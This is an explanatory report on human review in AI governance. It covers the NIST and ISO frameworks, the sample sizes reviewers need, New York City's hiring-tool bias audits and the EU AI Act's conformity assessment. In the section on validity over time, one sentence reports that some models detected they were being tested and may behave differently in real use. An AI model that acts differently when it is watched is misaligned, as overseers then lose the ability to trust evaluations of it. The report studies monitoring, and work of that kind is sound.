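# Manual review in AI governance: why rules rely on it, where it fails and what could replace it

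## What manual review of AI systems is and why governance is built on it

AI governance is the body of laws, technical standards and company rules that determine who may build or use an artificial intelligence (AI) system, on what conditions, and who is responsible for the harm it causes. Most of these rules rely on people to check AI systems. Before a bank uses a credit-scoring model, a risk officer reads a file about it and signs off. When an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself) is about to delete a file, a programmer sees a prompt and clicks yes or no. Both are examples of manual review, in which a person examines an AI system, documents about it, or its outputs and actions, and judges whether they are acceptable.

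The alternative is to let software do some or all of the examining, mainly because it can handle far more volume. The largest AI services answer more requests in a day than one person could read in a lifetime, and a developer can change the model behind a service overnight. Lawmakers and standards bodies still require human review, partly out of habit but also for other reasons.

### Kinds of review

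Reviews differ in what the reviewer examines. Often the reviewer reads documents, such as a description of the training data, a risk assessment or a company policy. Documents are quick to read and can describe a whole system, but a reviewer who has nothing else depends on whoever wrote them and won't learn of faults the developer overlooked. Test results are closer to the system itself. Someone has run it on chosen inputs and counted the errors, and the reviewer judges whether the count is low enough and whether the inputs resembled real use. The most direct method is to read outputs or actions one at a time, such as a chatbot's answers or the commands that a coding agent proposes. The reviewer then sees what the system actually does, but the number of records to read keeps growing.

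Timing matters as much. A review can happen once before release, at intervals (such as every year), or at every action. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) notes that testing before release is now common, though testers mostly do it in controlled settings that leave out much of real use. Human oversight is at the other end of the range. An organisation assigns a person to watch a system in use, with the power to question, override or stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires this for some systems.

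Reviews also differ in who carries them out. In a self-assessment, the developer or user of a system checks it against the rules and declares the result. An audit examines a system or organisation against stated criteria and is usually done by someone other than its maker. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sorts reviewers by how much of the system they can see. With "white-box" access they can inspect the model's internals and training data, with "black-box" access they can only try inputs and see the outputs, and "grey-box" access lies in between.

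| Who reviews | Usual access | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own teams | White-box | Check training data, run safety tests, attack the system to find weaknesses |
| Outside auditors | Grey-box | Assess documents and test methods, run tests under controlled access |
| Regulators | Grey-box or white-box | Check safety, privacy and consumer-protection duties, read documents or logs |
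| Researchers and civil society | Black-box | Probe a released system for bias or unsafe answers |
| Users | Black-box | Report failures that they meet in everyday use |

Reviewers with more access to a system are less independent. The company's own staff can see everything, but their employer loses money if they find a problem. The outsiders with least to lose can examine only the system's answers. Paid auditors have partial access and are often paid by the organisation they examine. Vadlamani and colleagues conclude that no single group has a complete view, and that users and researchers sometimes notice behaviour that never appeared in the developer's tests.

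### What NIST and ISO ask people to do

Two documents shape much of what organisations do, and both are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. One is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The framework's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which lists what an organisation should achieve, has four functions.

Under "govern", an organisation gives people roles and training, plans periodic reviews and decides how often to hold them. Its executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. Under "map", staff write down what a system is for, whom it could harm and how people will oversee it, which should let them make a first decision on whether to go ahead. Under "measure", they test the system before release and regularly while it is in use. NIST wants experts who did not build the system, or independent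 assessors, to take part in regular assessments, and it wants staff to record the risks they cannot or will not measure. Under "manage", the organisation acts on what it has learned.

Nearly every item on the list requires someone to make a decision. NIST calls for "appropriate methods and metrics" and leaves the choice to the organisation. It doesn't prescribe an error rate or sample size, and it warns that the actions it lists "do not constitute a checklist". NIST is now revising this first version.

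The other document is ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. ISO describes it as the first international standard for AI management systems. ISO (2023) defines a management system as the connected elements of an organisation that set policies and objectives, together with the processes for reaching them. The term therefore refers to the people, roles and procedures around the AI, not to a piece of software.

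An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, and assesses both the risks of its systems and their effects on individuals and societies. It draws up a "statement of applicability", which lists the safeguards it has chosen and justifies each one it includes or leaves out. Internal auditors then check the arrangements, management reviews them, and staff correct what falls short. The organisation decides how to do most of this, because ISO deliberately avoided specific guidance on management processes. National standards bodies also publish the standard, and SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards institute, published the European edition in May.

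A good part of the labour in manual review goes into collecting evidence before anyone judges it. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies prepared for older security and privacy audits before automation. Staff took screenshots of cloud settings, exported configurations, and compiled them into workpapers for the auditor. The paper puts the effort at more than a hundred person-hours per audit cycle. That figure is rough and comes from people proposing an automated replacement, but the routine is familiar.

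### What a certificate covers

ISO does not issue certificates itself, so an organisation that wants to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 asks an independent certification body. Since July 2025 these bodies have had their own rules for AI work, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) wrote to make such audits consistent and credible. To keep auditors from assessing their own work, the final draft of those rules bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management (ISO, 2025). It also bars them from carrying out a client's internal audits, even under another name.

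The certificate covers the organisation rather than its products. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 8* (2016), slides from a body that accredits certifiers, sets out the general limits. A client may not print the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or suggest that the certifier has approved a product, service or process. The draft of ISO/IEC 42006 makes the same distinction for certifiers' insurance, which covers damage that follows from breaches of organisational duties and "is not product liability". A company that wants a certificate for an AI product needs a separate scheme under another standard, ISO/IEC 17065, although the product certifier may take the management certificate into account to avoid repeating work.

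Suppose a company sells software that reads chest X-rays. An auditor of its management system might confirm that staff assess risks every quarter, log complaints and correct their mistakes. The company could pass this audit even if its software missed tumours. A test of the software would involve running it on several thousand X-rays with known diagnoses and counting the errors.

The certificate is still some evidence about products. ISO 9001, the older standard for quality management, is based on the assumption that good processes lead to good products. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, which the International Accreditation Forum issued with ISO, tells customers to expect a certified organisation to supply products that consistently meet requirements. The assumption is fairly safe for a factory that makes the same part all day, but riskier for a model that learned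 its behaviour from data, because a well-run team can follow every procedure and still not know how the model will respond to an unusual input.

### Why the rules rely on people

AI governance relies on manual review partly because the rules use words such as "appropriate", "reasonable" and "acceptable". Drafters choose these words because they cannot list every system and every harm in advance, so somebody has to decide what each word means for a particular model in a particular hospital or bank. A person can also notice kinds of faults that the designer of an automated test did not anticipate. Exact numbers still require judgement, because people can disagree about which number should count.

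Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The newsroom ProPublica argued that the tool was unfair to Black defendants because of its false positives, meaning people it rated high-risk who did not reoffend. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race.

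Both sides can be right. In an invented example, 40 of the 100 people in group A reoffend. The tool labels 50 people as high-risk, and 30 of them reoffend. In group B, 30 of 100 people reoffend, and the tool labels 25 as high-risk, of whom 15 reoffend. In both groups, 60% of people labelled high-risk and 20% of those labelled low-risk reoffend, so the tool is calibrated. But it wrongly labels as high-risk 20 of the 60 people in group A who don't reoffend, or 33%, compared with 10 of 70 in group B, or 14%. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool is imperfect, no adjustment can make the labels mean the same thing in both groups and also equalise the rates of both kinds of error.

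A computer can instantly calculate every figure in that example, but deciding which figure a court should care about is a moral and legal choice that someone with the proper authority must make. This is a better argument for having people set the criteria than for having them check every case, because software can apply a measure every day once a court has chosen it.

Rules also need someone to be answerable. This is why NIST wants executives to take responsibility for decisions about risk, and why ISO/IEC 42001 defines the "governing body" as the people accountable for how the organisation performs. A board can dismiss an executive and a court can fine a company, but neither can penalise a script. Someone who must sign has a reason to look first, and investigators can later ask that person what they saw and why they approved it. This only works if the signatory has the time to look, enough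 information to understand what they are looking at, and the power to refuse, because someone with none of these can only take the blame.

Manual review also gives the people affected by a decision a chance to be heard. Someone who has lost a benefit or a loan may want to explain a circumstance that the form didn't cover to a person who can change the outcome. Under European data protection law, when a company makes certain important decisions by machine alone, the person affected can demand human intervention and contest the result. Because a hearing has value in itself, this reason for manual review holds even if the human makes as many mistakes as the machine.

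Manual review fails if the reviewer just repeats whatever is on the screen. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept what a machine proposes without enough checking. A person may follow a wrong recommendation, or may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. This can happen even to people who aren't lazy, because after a tool has been right 99 times in a row, checking it again feels like wasted effort, and usually is.

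Many of these review methods are older than computers. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 made companies appoint auditors to examine their accounts, and inspectors and test laboratories have long checked boilers and electrical goods for safety. AI governance adopted their use of outside reviewers, written criteria, sampled records and certificates that expire. Regulators who adopt these methods benefit from a trained profession and a body of law on what counts as negligence. ISO gave ISO/IEC 42001 the same clause structure as its standards for quality, safety, security and privacy so that organisations can run them together. However, a financial auditor examines the accounts of a year that has ended, and toasters of the same model are much alike, whereas some AI systems keep learning and change their behaviour while in use, as ISO notes in its introduction to ISO/IEC 42001.

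### Four questions to ask of any review

How much any of these reasons is worth in practice depends on how well the review works, and four questions cover most of that.

**Coverage** is the share of systems, outputs or actions that a reviewer examines. It can fall to zero without anyone noticing. Bandara and colleagues describe "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that engineers put into use without telling the compliance staff, who therefore cannot review them.

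The detection rate is the share of real faults in the reviewed records that a reviewer notices, and the miss rate is the share they overlook. An organisation can estimate both by planting known faults among the records, or by having a second reader check the same records more thoroughly. A reviewer could reach a 100% detection rate by rejecting everything, so the organisation also needs to count false alarms, which are acceptable items that a reviewer or a check wrongly blocks or flags.

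A review has **validity over time** if its finding remains true after the system, its data or its use changes. In a commentary for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the lawyer Anjella Shirkhanloo describes two ways a finding can become outdated. The world can change so that it no longer resembles the data the model learned from, which makes the model less accurate. Or a supplier can update the model without announcing it, so that the customer's risk assessment describes the old version.

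Rao and colleagues, who held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers for NIST, add that a finding may not have been true even when it was made. The same input can produce different outputs, and some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. The workshops left basic questions open, including who should monitor a system after release, how often, and how much of the work people should do themselves.

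**Does anyone act?** Follow-up is whether a fault, once found, leads to a correction, a penalty or a halt. ISO defines corrective action as removing the cause of a failure and preventing its return, so fixing only the one bad output that a reviewer found would not qualify.

If a reviewer reads a random 5% of outputs and notices 60% of the faults in them, and the organisation acts on half of those findings, it has dealt with 1.5% of all the faults (0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5). This figure is too low when one finding leads engineers to a common cause, because a single repair can then remove thousands of faults. But the reviewer first has to come across at least one example.

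### How many records does a reviewer need to read?

Suppose that a fault occurs in a share *p* of a system's outputs, and that a reviewer picks *n* records at random. The chance that any one record is free of the fault is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them are is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of meeting the fault at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For this to reach 95%, the reviewer needs

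*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. If the reviewer notices only a share *d* of the faults, the number to read becomes 3/(*pd*), so a reviewer who misses half the faults must read twice as much.

| Fault occurs in | Records to read | Hours at three minutes each | Hours if the reviewer notices half the faults |
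|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |

So one person needs two days to find a fault that occurs once in a hundred outputs. Finding one that occurs once in 10,000 outputs takes about 37 weeks, or 75 if the reviewer catches only half of the faults. At that lower rate, the fault would still occur about a hundred times a day in a service that produces a million outputs daily.

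By the same arithmetic, a reviewer who has read 300 records and found no instance of a fault can say with 95% confidence only that it occurs in fewer than about 1 in 100. A reviewer who reads 3/*p* records will probably see the fault at least once, but estimating how common it is takes far more reading. To get within about 20% of the true rate, a reviewer needs to find roughly a hundred examples. If the fault occurs in 1 in 10,000 records, that means reading about a million.

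These figures rest on several assumptions, most of which don't hold in real reviews. Three minutes is an arbitrary allowance, generous for a short chatbot answer and far too little for a long agent log. The calculation also assumes that each fault is visible in a single record, but no single rejected job application will reveal that a hiring tool favours men. The reviewer must draw records one by one from the whole pool, because someone who pulls all of last Tuesday's records will miss a fault that occurs only at weekends, however many they read. The fault rate must also stay constant during the review, which is unlikely over 37 weeks if the supplier updates the model every month. Ten reviewers would finish in under four weeks, at the same total cost.

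Reviewers who know where faults are likely to be can check fewer records by looking there instead of sampling at random. Suppose half of all faults are in 1% of the records, perhaps those that drew complaints. Faults are then fifty times as common in that 1% as they are overall. If the overall rate is 1 in 10,000, the rate in that group is 1 in 200, and reviewers need to check 600 records (30 hours) instead of 30,000. However, the other half of the faults are in records that nobody reviews.

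## New York City's yearly bias audits of hiring tools

Many New York City employers that use software to screen job applicants must hire an outside auditor to check it for bias every year and must publish the results. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in late 2021, created this requirement. No other jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and has enforced them since 5 July 2023. The audit's calculations are mostly simple division, so if the audit fails to protect applicants, arithmetic errors are unlikely to be the cause.

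Employers use these tools because they receive so many applications. The hospital group NYU Langone Health told the city, in a comment posted on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one financial year. A recruiter who spent three minutes on each would need about 18,400 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work.

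### Which employers need an audit

Local Law 144 applies to "automated employment decision tools", such as programs that score résumés, rank candidates or recommend whom to interview. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached by other means. The law can cover a program that only selects which résumés a recruiter reads, even if it doesn't make the final choice.

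Suppose two hospitals buy the same résumé-scoring program. One interviews everybody who scores above 70, so it needs an audit. The other doesn't need one, because it gives equal weight to the score, the applicant's experience and their references. An applicant has no way of knowing which hospital is which.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023 and analysed the 46 comments from the city's final round of consultation. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt. Some of the researchers had submitted comments themselves, alongside civil society groups, so they weren't neutral observers. But the rule's wording does leave employers to judge how much weight a score carries.

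Employers, not the tools' vendors, must get the audit, mainly because the city has little power over software firms based elsewhere. This makes the auditor's job harder because the vendor often holds the data, and the interviewees described great difficulty in getting data from either vendors or employers. Auditors must not have helped to build or use the tool, and must not be employed by, or have a financial stake in, the employer or the vendor. Clients still choose and pay their auditors, which creates a conflict of interest, as it does in security certification.

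### The impact ratio

An auditor starts with the selection rate, which is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor calculates this ratio for both sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, a total of 23 ratios per tool.

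US regulators have long used a "four-fifths rule", under which they generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method works against a group. The 0.75 in the example would fall below that threshold. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls the test only a rule of thumb.

As Groves and colleagues point out, Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and an employer whose tool does badly may keep using it as long as it publishes the figures. Other discrimination laws still apply, but somebody would have to bring a case under them. In one of the tables DCWP offers as a model of how to present an audit, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit" with a tool whose ratio for Asian women is 0.33.

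When a hiring tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, auditors find the median score of all applicants and compare the share of each group that scores above it. This can hide a large gap. Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 4% ÷ 16% = 0.25. Employers set their own cut-offs, and the auditor doesn't have to test them.

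In small groups, a ratio can look bad by chance. DCWP's other example is a tool that screens résumés, and these are four of its 14 combined groups:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.877 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

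The tool advanced 7 of the 17 Native American women, which puts their ratio just below 0.8. One more would have raised it to 0.90. These women make up less than 2% of the data, and DCWP lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that small if the auditors justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate. This keeps some noise out of the results, but the smallest groups often get no ratio.

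### Data, publication and penalties

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of real people whom the tool has assessed. Several employers may pool their records, and an employer that has never used the tool can rely on an audit of other employers' applicants. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use test data instead, and the summary must explain where that data came from.

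Before using the tool, the employer posts the summary on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the figures for each group, and the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use such a tool. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. After a year, the employer must get a new audit or stop using the tool.

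The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts separately, according to the text of the law on intro.nyc, a site that tracks Council bills. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for 365 days. It adds that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advert. Littler, an employment law firm, reads the law as giving applicants the right to sue, but Wright and colleagues disagree.

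### What researchers found on employers' websites

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audit reports and notices as a job seeker would. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports posted by 18 (5%) and notices posted by 13 (3%).

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer for which the students found no report might use no such tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might still be looking for an auditor, have posted its report on a page the students missed, or have seen the results and kept them private. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers who comply but not the ones who don't.

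For a later, larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published by early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations. About 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, had an audit. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on civil rights, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

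The two studies' findings can both be true because each audit contains many impact ratios. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. If 4% of ratios fall below 0.8 and the ratios are independent, an audit with 23 ratios has a chance of 1 − 0.96²³, or about 61%, of including at least one below 0.8. Even a fair tool would produce some low ratios by chance in small groups. So neither figure is a good estimate of how many tools discriminate.

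Missing data make the ratios harder still to interpret. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the people with missing details far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and there are *x* people whose group is unknown. If all *x* belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie somewhere between

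*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all the missing people, and the upper limit that it advanced them all.

DCWP's résumé example includes 250 people of unknown race or sex. Among those whose race and sex are known, 170 of 390 Black applicants advanced, for a ratio of 0.84. If all 250 were also Black, the group's selection rate would be between 27% and 66%, depending on how many of them advanced, and its ratio would be between 0.51 and 1.27. That is very unlikely, but if the 250 had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, about 38 would be Black, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.77, still below the 0.8 threshold. Across the published audits, 70% of ratios could be below 0.8 under the first assumption and 28% under the second. These are worst cases, not estimates, but they show that a reassuring ratio is weak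 evidence when an audit has many unknowns.

About 16% of reports relied on test data, which could be worse than missing data. In some of these audits, a random-number function generated the invented applicants' scores. Such scores don't systematically favour any group, so auditing them reveals nothing about the hiring tool. In another audit that used test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

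Even when the records were real, readers often couldn't tell how many came from the employer that had posted the audit. Several companies' reports contained identical results, possibly because they drew on the same pool of records. In 86% of audits the researchers couldn't find when the employer began using the tool, a date the law requires, and in 62% they couldn't identify the job. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even where most applicants' details were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

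The yearly deadline did little to keep the findings current. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new audits appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, and without version numbers nobody could tell whether the tool had changed between audits. Some employers and auditors posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the previous year's figures.

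### The city's review of 32 companies

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the system "ineffective". DCWP had received just two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026).

When the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's public information line, to file complaints themselves, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Even if every call had reached DCWP, it might not have received many more complaints, since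 rejected applicants seldom know whether a tool assessed them, let alone whether it needed an audit.

DCWP had also checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits, but DLA Piper gives the same numbers.

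The Comptroller called the 17 only potential violations. If all of them were real, DCWP's detection rate was about 6%, and if half were false alarms, it would still be only about 12%. The agency had the published audits of just 32 companies to read, so volume doesn't explain the low rate. It didn't use the enforcement workbook it had for the purpose, or consult the city's technology office, which had the expertise DCWP lacked.

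In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then DCWP's commissioner, acknowledged that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the administration in office when the law passed had given it no new resources (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described the agency's approach as "education-first".

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. This defence is weak because most of the test calls didn't reach the agency. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to monitor the yearly audits and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, set up ways to find violations without a complaint, or investigate all of the potential violations in the Comptroller's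 report.

It is unclear whether the law lets DCWP investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues write that it does not. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found that it does, but that DCWP rarely opens such investigations.

The agency has been more combative in 2026 under a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine had promised to regulate AI by enforcing existing laws. Enforcement of Local Law 144 has been slow to increase. Levine's March testimony to the Council, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel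 A.A. Levine* (2026), described recent cases that included a $38.9 million settlement with Starbucks over the city's Fair Workweek Law and several new lawsuits, but nothing under Local Law 144. In May, Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an office inside DCWP that would take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement.

### How much each weakness matters

A spreadsheet can calculate all 23 ratios in a second. The biggest loss of coverage comes before an audit starts, when an employer decides that it doesn't need one. Nobody knows how many of the 373 employers without a report should have had one. If a fifth of the 391 employers used a covered tool, the 18 reports would cover 23% of those that did. If half used one, the reports would cover 9%.

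Stricter enforcement could solve part of this problem. Inspectors could ask recruiters how they use the scores and catch employers that wrongly claimed an exemption. But the hospital that really does give the score a third of the weight would still owe no audit. The law would need a wider definition to cover it, perhaps one that included any tool that scores or ranks applicants.

Missing data affect what the audits show more than how many are done. Enforcement would help less with this problem, because an employer can comply by stating how many people the auditor left out, even if that is most of them. A limit on the share of people left out for missing data would be simple to write but harder to meet, because some applicants may not want to tell an employer their race.

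Employers also have a reason not to publish their audit results. Someone suing for discrimination could use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence, and such a case can cost far more than the city's fines. Employers whose tools do worst therefore risk the most by publishing, which may be one reason the published ratios look as good as they do.

Passive enforcement is probably the easiest of these weaknesses to correct. More active enforcement alone would produce more and tidier reports, but employers could still keep a tool that did badly because they have no duty to act on a bad result. On this evidence, the narrow definition did the most damage, and the lack of that duty limits what fixing the other weaknesses could achieve.

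### What the disclosures made possible

Even so, the law brought figures into public view that employers had no general duty to publish before and still don't have to publish for human recruiters. A recruiter who rejects a résumé after a ten-second glance may be more biased than the software, but the public sees no impact ratio for that recruiter's decisions.

Outsiders have made good use of the figures. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate their limits for missing data only because DCWP's last round of changes to the rule required employers to state the number of unknowns. The 32 companies that DCWP and the Comptroller checked came from lists published by Cornell University and the ACLU. Without published audits, those lists could not have been compiled, and the Comptroller could not have shown how much DCWP had missed.

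Job seekers have gained less. With notices from 13 of 391 employers, few applicants could have used the information to decide where to apply.

Some of the remedies that Gerchick and colleagues propose are cheap. Employers would file each audit with the agency, which would keep all of them, including old versions, on one public site. The files would be machine-readable and include the tool's version number. Software could then flag an expired audit, a missing date or an impossible number as soon as an audit was filed. An impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, so it should never exceed 1. Yet 54% of the published audits contained at least one ratio that did, mostly because auditors differed over which groups could serve as the comparison. These checks would still miss every employer that decided it had nothing to file.

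## The EU AI Act: self-assessment, paperwork and human oversight

The European Union's AI Act covers many of the same hiring tools as New York City's law and demands much more of the companies that sell them. However, it lets vendors check their own tools and declare them compliant without an outside auditor. After that, the Act relies heavily on the people using a tool to notice when it goes wrong.

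The Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, but most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs outside approval, such as a lift or a medical device. Others are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, grading exams, scoring borrowers, policing or border control. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027, so there is no record yet of how well the checks work.

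### One hiring tool's path through the Act

The Act gives separate duties to the "provider" of an AI system and its "deployer". For a program that reads CVs and ranks the candidates, the provider is the vendor and the deployer is the employer that uses it.

The vendor first decides whether its tool is high-risk. A tool on the Annex III list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only detects duplicate applications. Tools that profile people can't use this exemption, and a program that ranks candidates on their work history almost certainly profiles them. A vendor that claims the exemption must write down its reasons and register the tool in a public EU database. The European Commission wanted to abolish this registration, but the law firm Cooley reports that the European Parliament and the member states' governments refused. In New York, outsiders couldn't tell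 an exempt employer from one that ignored the law. The EU database should at least show how many vendors claimed an exemption, though not how many never registered.

Article 9, on risk management, requires the vendor to list the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the tool against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. The vendor then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and repeats the process throughout the tool's life. A CV program, for example, might mark down people with career breaks, many of whom are mothers.

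The vendor records all this in a technical file (Article 11), along with the tool's design, training data and test results. The software must also log events automatically (Article 12). The Act sets minimum log contents for systems that identify people at a distance, but not for hiring tools, so the hiring tool's vendor chooses what to log.

Before selling the tool, the vendor carries out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. *Annex VI* of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, reproduces online, lists three checks. The vendor confirms that its quality management system complies, that the technical file shows the tool complies, and that its design process and monitoring plan match the file. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark that many European products carry, and registers the tool.

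The employer's duties begin when it starts using the tool. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the employer to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and keep the logs for at least six months. The employer must also tell workers and applicants that it uses the tool. If it has reason to think the tool poses a risk, it must stop using the tool and inform the vendor and the authorities.

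*Article 72* requires vendors to do post-market monitoring, which means collecting evidence on how a tool performs once customers are using it. Vendors must do this "actively and systematically" for as long as the tool is in use, and the data may come from customers.

| Step | Who checks | Who outside the two companies sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management and technical file | Vendor | Authorities, if they ask |
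| Conformity assessment | Vendor | The public sees the declaration and a database entry, but not the file |
| Human oversight | Employer's staff | Nobody, unless an authority investigates |
| Logs | Vendor and employer | Authorities, if they ask |
| Post-market monitoring | Vendor | Authorities receive reports of serious incidents |

A European inspector who requests the file on a hiring tool will learn far more about it than a New York audit reveals. The public will learn less, because the Act doesn't require vendors or employers to publish how often the tool selects people from each group. Penalties are much higher than New York's, at up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But an authority must first request the file, and New York's experience suggests that an agency that waits for complaints may request very few.

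The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. A company that hires graduates once a year could lawfully delete one year's logs before it can compare them with the next year's, unless it decides that its purpose requires keeping them longer.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

A notified body is an organisation, usually a private company, that a member state has approved to assess products before sale. The Commission's text of *Article 43* sets out which AI systems need one.

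| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, exam grading, credit scoring and everything else in Annex III except biometrics | The vendor |
| Biometrics, where the vendor applies official standards in full | The vendor or a notified body, as the vendor chooses |
| Biometrics, where standards are missing or the vendor applies only part of them | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law, often a notified body |

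For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

The Act's drafters let vendors assess their own hiring tools because, they said, professional certifiers knew product safety but had little experience of harms such as discrimination. They intended this for an initial phase, and the Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring tools and other self-assessed uses in Annex III. Before doing so, it must consider whether self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies, which carry out the outside assessments, have enough staff.

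A notified body can test the system as well as read the vendor's file. The Commission's text of *Annex VII* gives it full access to the training and test data where relevant. It can require more tests, and if the vendor's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own. It can also inspect the trained model, but only after it has exhausted other reasonable means. After issuing a certificate, it carries out periodic audits and may test the system again. The vendor chooses the notified body but must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another one.

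These periodic audits are the biggest difference between the two routes. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, point out that self-assessment examines the vendor's quality management only once. They argue that a single inspection can't establish whether a system complies if it keeps learning, or if nobody can fully predict its behaviour. All four work for Germany's accreditation body, which approves outside assessors, so they could be expected to favour outside assessment. But the lack of follow-up audits is clear from the text of the Act.

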